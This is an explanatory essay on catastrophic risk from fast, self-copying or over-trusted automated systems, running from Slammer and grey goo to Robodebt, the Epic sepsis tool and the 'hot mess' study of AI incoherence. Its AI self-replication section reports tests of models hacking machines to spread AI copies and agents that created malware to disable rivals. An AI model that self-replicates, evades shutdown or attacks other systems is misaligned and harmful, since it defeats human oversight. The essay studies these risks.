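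Automatic limits seem more promising, because they don't slow the system down until something goes wrong. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, a very simple check for one of Scaruffi's cops to run. But such limits work only if somebody connects and tests them. The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 that required brokers to have controls of this sort, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about them five months before the disaster.

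None of these events, however, came close to a global catastrophe. People did stop the systems, and much of the damage was reversible. The exchanges cancelled the worst trades in the 2010 crash, and most prices recovered the same afternoon. Some of the money Knight lost went to other traders.

But markets are unusually easy to repair, because they keep complete records and an exchange can cancel a trade after it has happened. Nobody can undo a missile strike in this way. The firewall attacker had obtained passwords and private keys, which a thief can still use after a server is switched off, and the researchers who discovered the campaign thought the attacker probably still had access to the network.

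People could also stop the trading programs because the programs didn't resist and ran on computers that their owners could locate. Under those conditions, speed can cause a large accident, but the harm ends when somebody shuts the programs down. To cause a global catastrophe, a fast system would have to control something that can do enormous, irreversible damage before people can respond, or be hard to switch off. A worm, for example, can be hard to switch off because it may already have copied itself to thousands of other machines.

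## Can something very small cause great harm?

A single copy of a computer worm may be able to do little. But if every copy makes another in each round, there are 2ⁿ copies after n rounds. That is about a thousand after 10 rounds, 65,536 after 16, and more than the number of people on Earth after 33. Growth depends on how quickly a copy can make another, not on how clever it is, and continues until the copies run out of space or energy or somebody stops them.

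Viruses show that something tiny and mindless can cause a catastrophe. The 1918 influenza virus, whose genome would fit on about five printed pages, killed tens of millions of people.

### A worm of 376 bytes

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the first worm to do widespread damage. It disabled several thousand of the about 60,000 computers then on the internet. Morris apparently didn't mean to damage anything, but a design mistake let copies pile up on infected machines until the machines were too slow to use.

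Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, studied a much faster worm, which began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Slammer was 376 bytes long, about as much as 60 words of English, and infected at least 75,000 machines. According to their first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. At that rate, one infected machine would become 65,536 after sixteen doublings, which take 136 seconds.

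The real spread slowed down for two reasons. Slammer chose addresses at random, so more and more of its attempts reached machines that already had it. If K machines are vulnerable and N of them have the worm, the number of new infections per second is

r × N × (1 − N/K)

where r is the number of machines a single copy infects per second at the start. Once half the vulnerable machines have the worm, half of the attempts that reach a vulnerable machine are wasted. By this formula alone, Slammer would have infected 90 per cent of 75,000 machines in about 2 minutes and 45 seconds. It took longer than that, though less than ten minutes, because the copies were also competing for the same connections. After about three minutes they were sending so much traffic that large parts of the network could not carry any more.

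Slammer contained no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of action, led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. Its author had also made two mistakes in the code that picked random addresses. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in an announcement from SDSC, a supercomputer centre in San Diego, that a slightly larger version could have erased the infected machines' hard drives.

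Network operators reacted quickly, and many were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could work at this speed. They added that a more sophisticated worm could have gone dormant after ten minutes. People would then have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

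### Machines that eat the biosphere

A computer worm can copy itself only onto computers, but in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build copies of themselves out of almost anything alive. He warned that they could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This danger became known as grey goo.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the idea to a wide audience. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, grouped tiny machines with robots and engineered organisms because all three could copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He also argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, while knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies. Self-copying software worried him less because at worst it disabled a machine or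 took down a network. The Slammer worm did roughly that three years later, but by then taking down a network could also interfere with flights and emergency calls.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast the tiny machines could spread, which Joy didn't do. He estimated that the smallest machine able to feed on all kinds of living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and would need perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. Starting from one such machine, it would take about 109 doublings to use up the carbon in every living thing on Earth, or three hours at 100 seconds per doubling. Freitas assumed slightly faster growth and got about two hours.

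He then explained why this couldn't happen. Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would take about a month to cover the planet, though releasing them in many places would shorten this. They might have to wait for scarce elements such as sulphur. The most serious limit was heat. On his assumptions, building each kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat, and releasing it all within a few hours would burn the living matter the machines needed. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months, and people would notice the warming.

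Almost all of the delay would come at the end. In one of Freitas's examples, the machines can copy themselves at full speed until they weigh about 0.001 per cent as much as all living things, and the last 17 doublings then take about seven months. This is reassuring if people are looking for the heat, but the machines could complete more than 90 of the 109 doublings before there was much heat to detect.

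Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would allow early detection in every case he examined. The least reassuring case is that of airborne machines living on sunlight and carbon dioxide, which could go from blocking 1 per cent of the sunlight to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. He hoped that dust monitors would detect them sooner, and that a fleet of defensive machines, built in advance, would remove them from the air.

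Nobody has built those defensive machines either. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) still considered such defences feasible but expected them to take significant effort. Joy thought such a shield would itself be dangerous. Freitas and Merkle also noted that real replicators would wear out or suffer damage, so a population would not keep doubling as steadily as the arithmetic suggests.

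Drexler later played down the danger. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarised a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix, which argued that useful manufacturing doesn't require free-living replicators. A machine the size of a desktop printer, with tiny parts fixed in place, could make products more simply and efficiently, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need. Drexler called grey goo an "obsolete distraction", though he accepted that no physical law rules it out. He thought the chief danger was deliberate misuse of the technology.

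This is a strong argument that someone trying to build a better factory won't produce grey goo by accident. It is weaker against malice, because efficiency doesn't matter to someone who wants a weapon, and people have written many computer worms without any commercial reason.

Grey goo remains hypothetical. Living things are a more pressing worry because they already copy themselves. In a 2024 article in *Science*, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones. Many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise these bacteria. The scientists thought they were at least ten years away.

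### AI models that copy themselves

The most powerful AI models need data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Smaller models, with up to about 30 billion parameters, can run on a good home computer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, points out that anyone can download these models and that no company controls where they run. If one of them could spread by itself, nobody could shut down all the copies centrally.

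In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks covering four parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting a model's parameters out of the developer's control, copying the model to new computers, and staying there for a long time. None of the models posed a credible threat of copying itself, but they succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

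The results were very different a year later, when Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) tested whether models could break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of an AI there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, though both were copying a Chinese model called Qwen rather than themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which has only 27 billion parameters, also reached 33 per cent. A Qwen model more than four times as large succeeded in at most 19 per cent, so a bigger model isn't always better at this.

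Qwen3.6-27B is small by current standards, but in the test it ran on an expensive data-centre chip. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman studied whether AI could spread across cheap household devices instead. They found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the necessary steps, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. One model with 9 billion parameters got an AI working on eight of nine kinds of hardware.

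Larger models could complete the whole sequence in a simplified test. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expected that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

Critics thought the test was too easy. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of a software company, complained that the models were explicitly told to spread and that the target machines didn't require a password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also reports the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere.

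That last objection is the most important. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), reports that GLM-5.2 was spreading a different model with only 8 billion parameters. According to the study's findings, a model that small couldn't have completed the whole sequence by itself. The test therefore showed that a large AI can distribute a small one, which is dangerous, but it didn't show that the copies could keep spreading without the large model.

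Palisade's results have a similar weakness. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might be far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Neither test settles the matter, because neither measured whether a copy could survive for months while people tried to remove it.

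Even a successful AI worm would spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about two million after 21 doublings, or nine weeks. The Slammer worm would have completed 21 doublings in three minutes if its growth had never slowed.

The copies might not be able to do much, either. Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. According to 量子位, it produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about a third of a word, so a page of text would take roughly a quarter of an hour. The researchers estimated that two million such devices would together provide about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips, while a large data centre has tens of thousands of comparable chips. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), had already infected two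 million devices without needing AI.

Britain's AI Security Institute describes possible consequences ranging from a nuisance, such as a persistent spam program, to costly cyberattacks. That range seems about right for the models of 2026. A worm of this sort could do much more harm if it reached computers that controlled something dangerous, but so could a worm without AI.

Security reports also describe AI that doesn't copy itself but helps make or run malicious software. In 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which used a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. In a real attack in October 2026, the attacker who broke into Palo Alto Networks' firewalls used AI as an assistant and chose a limited set of targets.

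ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other During Simulated Testing* describes an Anthropic test in August 2026 in which several AI agents received conflicting programming jobs on the same simulated computer, without knowing about one another. Within four hours they had created self-copying malware to disable their rivals. This happened in a closed test, but it shows that AI agents can create a worm without anyone asking for one.

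### Cheap robots in large numbers

Small machines can also be dangerous if a factory makes them in large numbers. The idea of replacing one capable machine with many simple ones goes back to a 1989 paper by the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Anita Flynn, *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*. They proposed exploring other planets with many robots weighing a kilogram or two instead of one large rover. "Out of control" meant only that nobody on Earth would steer them. If each of 20 robots has an even chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is about one in a million.

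The same reasoning applies to weapons. In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that find and kill people on their own. An ordinary drone usually needs its own pilot, which limits how many an army can use at once. If the drones chose their own targets, a small group could launch as many as it could afford. Paul Scharre, who wrote about flash wars, objected that the film assumed nobody would develop an effective defence.

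Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, most of which needed human pilots, so cheap drones already exist in huge numbers. But factories have to build each drone, whereas a computer worm copies itself. Suppose each drone can kill one person and one in ten succeeds. Killing ten million people, a common threshold for a global catastrophe, would then take 100 million drones, or about 50 years of Ukraine's 2024 output. A larger country could make them faster, but it would need many factories, and other countries would probably notice. Attacks that kill thousands of people are much easier to imagine.

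### Could a simple replicator survive a planned defence?

Simple replicators can be easy to stop because they don't adapt to new defences. Slammer did the same thing every time, so engineers could block it with a single rule once they recognised its traffic. A replicator that could find a way around new defences would need more code or more intelligence, which would make it larger and probably slower. The comparison below assumes that an AI worm carries a 26-billion-parameter model, compressed to half a byte per parameter, and doubles every three days. Code Red was a worm that infected about 359,000 machines in 2001.

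| Replicator | Size | Doubling time | Time for 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | 8.5 seconds | 2 minutes 16 seconds |
| Code Red | About 4,000 bytes | 37 minutes | About 10 hours |
| AI worm (hypothetical) | About 13 billion bytes | 3 days | 48 days |

Size isn't the only reason for these differences. Moore and colleagues thought someone could make any reasonably small worm nearly as fast as Slammer. But the AI worm would be about 35 million times as large as Slammer. The objection is right that adaptability has drawbacks, because moving that much data takes time and may attract attention.

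Small models are improving quickly, however, and an AI worm could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware can't. In one of Anthropic's tests, small models succeeded at a setup task 45 per cent of the time in the first generation and up to 84 per cent in later ones, because the later copies could learn from the earlier ones. If the worm took days to double in number, people would have a chance to respond, but someone whose television box is infected may never find out.

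A replicator can also adapt without being intelligent. When a virus copies itself, it makes mistakes, and the few that help it evade our immune systems spread. That is why manufacturers have to keep updating the influenza vaccine. Computer programs don't normally evolve like this, because a random change to a program usually breaks it. But people can do the adapting for them. The people who wrote Conficker, a fairly simple worm that infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards, released new versions when defenders blocked the old ones.

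A planned defence also has to be in place before the replicator arrives. Six months before the Slammer worm appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, but at least 75,000 machines still didn't have the patch when the worm spread. The smallpox virus never evolved a way around the vaccine, yet eradicating it took 184 years, from Edward Jenner's first vaccination in 1796 to the official declaration in 1980. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century.

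## What happens when limited systems are given important decisions?

People deliberately put some limited systems in charge, so these systems don't have to break in as computer worms do. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered this a more pressing danger than superintelligence. He feared that people would give machines that understand almost nothing "authority far beyond their competence". Hall had already warned in 2007 of "human idiots putting their AI idiots in charge".

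The science writer Ronald Bailey also warned against powerful but dumb machines, in Reason's *How Artificial Stupidity Can Kill Us All* (2015). His main example comes from a novel in which a programmer tells an e-mail assistant to do whatever it must to get the computing resources it needs, and the program is extremely good at persuading people. Bailey also mentions Bostrom's paperclip machine, which is just as effective. He seems to call such machines dumb because they aren't conscious and only carry out their programming, so his essay is mostly about badly chosen goals. Dennett and Hall worried about incompetence, which has a much longer record.

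### How sensible decisions add up

Dennett thought people would give up control gradually, because each step "makes good local sense". It would be silly to do long sums on paper when a calculator is faster and almost never wrong. If a program diagnoses illnesses more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people remember what the machines can't do and keep their own skills, but he thought both would be difficult.

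Suppose a hospital's doctors make the right diagnosis 90 per cent of the time and a program does so 95 per cent of the time. The hospital sensibly lets the program decide. Ten years later the doctors are out of practice and right only 75 per cent of the time. Then a new disease appears, and the program's accuracy drops to 80 per cent. The hospital should still keep using the program, even though patients are now worse off than they were before it arrived.

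People also tend to trust a machine more than the evidence justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. They miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or follow its advice despite better evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found both mistakes. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid.

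### The missile alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system was conventional automation, not AI in the modern sense. The Soviet Union had brought it into service that year to extend the warning of an attack from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30.

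*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight caused the alarm. The sun, the satellite and an American missile field in Montana had lined up, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it would have looked like hot missile exhaust.

In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalls that the screen rated the missile alert's reliability as "highest" and that his instructions were to go by the computer. Other operators had detected no missiles, but the rules gave them only a supporting role. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He wasn't sure he was right until 23 minutes later. If he had reported an attack, he said, "nobody would have said a word against it". Investigators later examined his conduct, and he believed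 they wanted a scapegoat.

Petrov probably deserves less credit than he often gets for preventing a nuclear war. He had at least three levels of command above him, and Soviet plans called for launching missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. But he couldn't be sure what his superiors would do, and they would have had only minutes to decide.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also did not use AI, did far more damage with even simpler automation. From July 2015 to November 2019, government computers took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming benefits. This method gives wrong results for anyone with an irregular income, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains.

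Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The computer divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year, which gives A$1,000 for each one, including those when she earned nothing. She therefore appears to have claimed too much, and unless she can explain the difference, the government declares that she owes it money.

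The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million. Judge Jonathan Beach (2026) writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government continued even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected the method and it had legal advice that the method was unlawful. He also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. In June 2026 he approved another A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it collected.

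Information Age reports that officials wanted to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year, which left little time for checking. A royal commission concluded that removing people from the process "was a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But the computers did what officials had designed them to do. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina compares Robodebt to giving a job to an underqualified employee, and blames the people who misjudged what the machine could do.

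### The sepsis alarm

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes closer to AI. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The first version, which the software company Epic released in 2018, was a statistical formula fitted to patient records. Medical researchers often call it AI, although it is far simpler than a language model.

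Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67 per cent, according to the NHLBI, an American government health institute. It also sent alerts for 18 per cent of patients, which is roughly 6,900 alerts to catch 843 cases, so about seven out of eight were false. The tool scored 0.63 on a standard measure of accuracy in the researchers' paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). This means that if you picked one patient with sepsis and one without, the tool would give the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

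Epic's own tests had shown much better results. One reason is that the formula's inputs included whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so it could score well by detecting cases doctors had already noticed. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis given its definition of sepsis, but considers that definition, based on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to patients.

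A newer version does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same measure. But at a setting that caught 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of its alerts were correct. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the newer version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

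These tests measured the tool's accuracy but not how many patients it harmed. Doctors still looked for sepsis themselves, so they could catch some of the cases it missed. The false alarms may be a bigger problem, because staff who see too many start to ignore real alarms.

### An unchecked answer from ChatGPT

Current AI can cause trouble even when nobody has formally put it in charge. In a 2026 case, a company called Inland Fireworks asked ChatGPT how to challenge Australian safety inspectors' seizure of A$80,000 worth of its fireworks. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* reports that, a day before the deadline, the company sent its application to the address ChatGPT had supplied, and the application never arrived. The commissioner refused to allow more time. The company will lose the fireworks and faces an estimated bill of more than A$100,000 for their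 destruction.

Somebody could have checked the address in a minute. Governments also skip such checks. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or semi-official documents. The harm in these cases was small, but people stop checking answers that sound confident and are usually right.

### What could turn an error into a catastrophe

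None of these errors came close to a global catastrophe. An error could be much worse if nobody can undo it. Even after refunding a debt, a government can't bring back someone who died because of that debt.

An error can also grow if people have no working way to overrule the system. The University of Michigan was able to switch off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses complained that there were too many (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). Robodebt's victims could appeal, but their victories didn't stop the scheme. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) criticizes a newer Australian government system because reviewers can only order it to decide again. An appeal achieves nothing if the system then repeats its mistake.

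People also can't overrule a system they don't know about. In 2025 California's state agencies reported using no high-risk automated decision systems. A year later they found six, according to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026).

The danger is even greater if many institutions use the same model. Suppose that 1,000 institutions each have a 1 per cent chance of making a certain error this year. On average ten will make it, whether or not their errors are connected, but if they all rely on the same model, a single flaw could make all 1,000 fail at once.

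| Arrangement | Average number of failures | Chance that any institution fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every institution errs independently | 10 | 99.996% | Practically zero |
| Four models, each used by 250 institutions | 10 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One model with a wholly shared error | 10 | 1% | 1% |

If the errors are independent, between 1 and 20 of the 1,000 institutions will nearly always fail. The others can help, and everyone can learn from what went wrong. If the error is fully shared, there are no failures 99 times out of 100, and 1 time in 100 all 1,000 institutions fail together. The shared model would probably have an excellent record until then, which would encourage even more institutions to adopt it.

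Using several models helps only if they have different weaknesses, and models from different companies may still share them, as the Go programs did. Hospitals tune the newer sepsis tool to their own patients, which probably makes its errors differ more between hospitals, but an event such as a pandemic could still make every hospital's version less accurate at once.

The 1983 false alarm is a good example of safeguards sharing a weakness. Petrov was suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks. If 28 independent checks each had an even chance of rejecting a false alarm, about one false alarm in 270 million would pass them all. The checks probably all relied on data from the same satellite. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the missile fields from a different angle, because sunlight wouldn't reflect towards both at once.

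Even a shared failure needn't be a catastrophe. If every hospital lost its sepsis tool, doctors would go back to checking patients for sepsis themselves, provided they still knew how. But if every electricity company on a continent shut down its grid in midwinter, no neighbouring grid could supply power, and a great many people could die before the companies restored it.

### Would institutions let this happen?

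Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to prevent most such disasters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world while people stayed in control. They argue that an organisation won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones. For example, no company would let a robot run a factory if it stole when sent to fetch paperclips quickly. Regulators and markets also punish carelessness. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence.

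Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, automatic stops, strict limits on what each system can access, and reversible actions to having a person approve every decision. They think that person tends to approve decisions without scrutiny, or else the organisation loses to less careful competitors.

Since some failures will happen anyway, they mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb a shock and keep working. They call for early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also want many competing models, because relying on a few creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, for example, so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one worm could infect a large share of them.

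Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that institutions are careful is weaker than it looks. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety, since complex models are harder to test. But Robodebt shows that a very simple method can still be badly wrong. They also use Epic's sepsis tool to show why hospitals need to be cautious, but hundreds of hospitals had adopted it despite its poor performance. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

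The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters, rather than the most careful, will determine how fast AI is adopted. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released an untested update to its chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, after which millions of people went back to asking it for facts. Individuals also bypass their institutions, as when a doctor consults a chatbot without a hospital committee's approval. The project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

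These figures measure how many people use AI, but not how much they let it decide. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether she has missed anything still decides for herself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Both sides' figures are now old. The forecasters are probably right about the speed of adoption, and automation bias can gradually turn advice into a decision without anyone approving the change.

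The forecasters also think that audits and access limits will fail against AI far more capable than people. They compare these measures to a good password, which stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. But they accept that the measures might work indefinitely if AI stayed limited. So the two sides disagree more about how long AI will stay limited than about how to control limited systems.

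Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is secret and it raises different problems. This is a serious omission, since weapons can do enormous, irreversible harm. According to the AI Futures Project, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. An intercontinental missile still takes about half an hour to arrive, so an officer who doubts a military AI's warning may have no more time to question it than Petrov did.

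## Do highly capable systems fail by pursuing wrong goals or by blundering?

Robodebt and the sepsis alarm caused trouble because they were too weak for the jobs people gave them. A much more capable system would make fewer mistakes, but some of them could do far more damage. It might steadily pursue a goal nobody wanted, as Bostrom's paperclip machine does, or it might blunder, doing things that serve no goal. People would have to guard against the first kind of failure as they would against an opponent, and the second as they would against an accident.

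### The hot-mess conjecture

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that many fears about superintelligence rest on an unstated assumption that a very intelligent machine will also be very consistent and will organise everything it does around one goal. Humans are the most intelligent animals on Earth, yet they break their own resolutions and want incompatible things. Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent entities generally behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory.

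He tested it with a small survey. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed goal. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living things, AI models and organisations, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

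These rankings are only the opinions of a few of Sohl-Dickstein's acquaintances, who had similar scientific backgrounds. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have been judging coherence by different standards. For example, a large company has thousands of goals while a thermostat has one, but the company doesn't necessarily undermine itself. People may also fail to recognise the goals of cleverer animals, so a crow could seem less coherent than a sea anemone simply because we understand less of what it is doing.

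Even if the conjecture is right, intelligent machines could still be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies consistently. An entity with an ability of 10 that applies 90 per cent of it consistently scores 9. One with an ability of 100 that applies only half of it consistently scores 50, so it is much less consistent but more than five times as effective.

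### Bias, variance and error incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks many times and compared the results with the correct ones. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The two add up to the model's error:

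error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Error incoherence is therefore the share of the error that comes from inconsistency. The table shows four invented systems that each try four times to hit a target of 10.

| System | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
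| C | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 12, 14, 12, 14 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

A and B have the same amount of error. A always hits the same wrong target, much as a machine with the wrong goal would. B is right on average but misses every time, in different directions. C is far more accurate than B but has the same error incoherence, because the measure describes the kind of errors a system makes, not their number or size.

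Error incoherence behaves oddly on tasks that a model can only pass or fail. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, with 1 as the target. A model that passes 90 per cent of the time has a squared bias of 0.1², or 0.01, and a variance of 0.09. Its total error is 0.1, so its error incoherence is 0.09/0.1, or 0.9. For a single pass-or-fail test, error incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that usually passes gets a high incoherence score whatever causes its occasional failures.

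### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues ran their tests in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 models. All of these are now well behind the leading models. The models answered difficult science questions, took an exam covering many subjects, and tried to fix 500 programming problems. They also answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

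The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every task and every model. In one example, which the researchers chose because the answers varied unusually widely, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. When the researchers instead changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning may give a model more opportunity to correct itself.

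On the exam's easier questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were more incoherent, because bias fell faster than variance as size increased. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The error falls from 10 to 3, but the incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.67. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

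The researchers also trained tiny models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards a mathematical function's lowest point. Each model learned from 20,000 example routes and then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. The larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, and *The Hot Mess of AI* interprets this to mean that they learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

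A highly capable machine that relentlessly pursues the wrong goal is less likely if much larger models learn in the same order. This experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion because the tiny models had one goal, which their trainers specified exactly, and no rival goal to learn by mistake. The smaller models' bias came from a lack of skill, whereas the paperclip machine's would come from pursuing a different goal.

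Inconsistent errors are also easier to reduce. If System B averaged four independent answers, its variance would fall from 9 to 2.25, but System A's average would stay at 13 however many answers it averaged. The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini by averaging up to 32 of its attempts at each science question. They warn that averaging is usually impractical when a system acts in the world. For example, a company can't average a system's attempts to delete its customer records.

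Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

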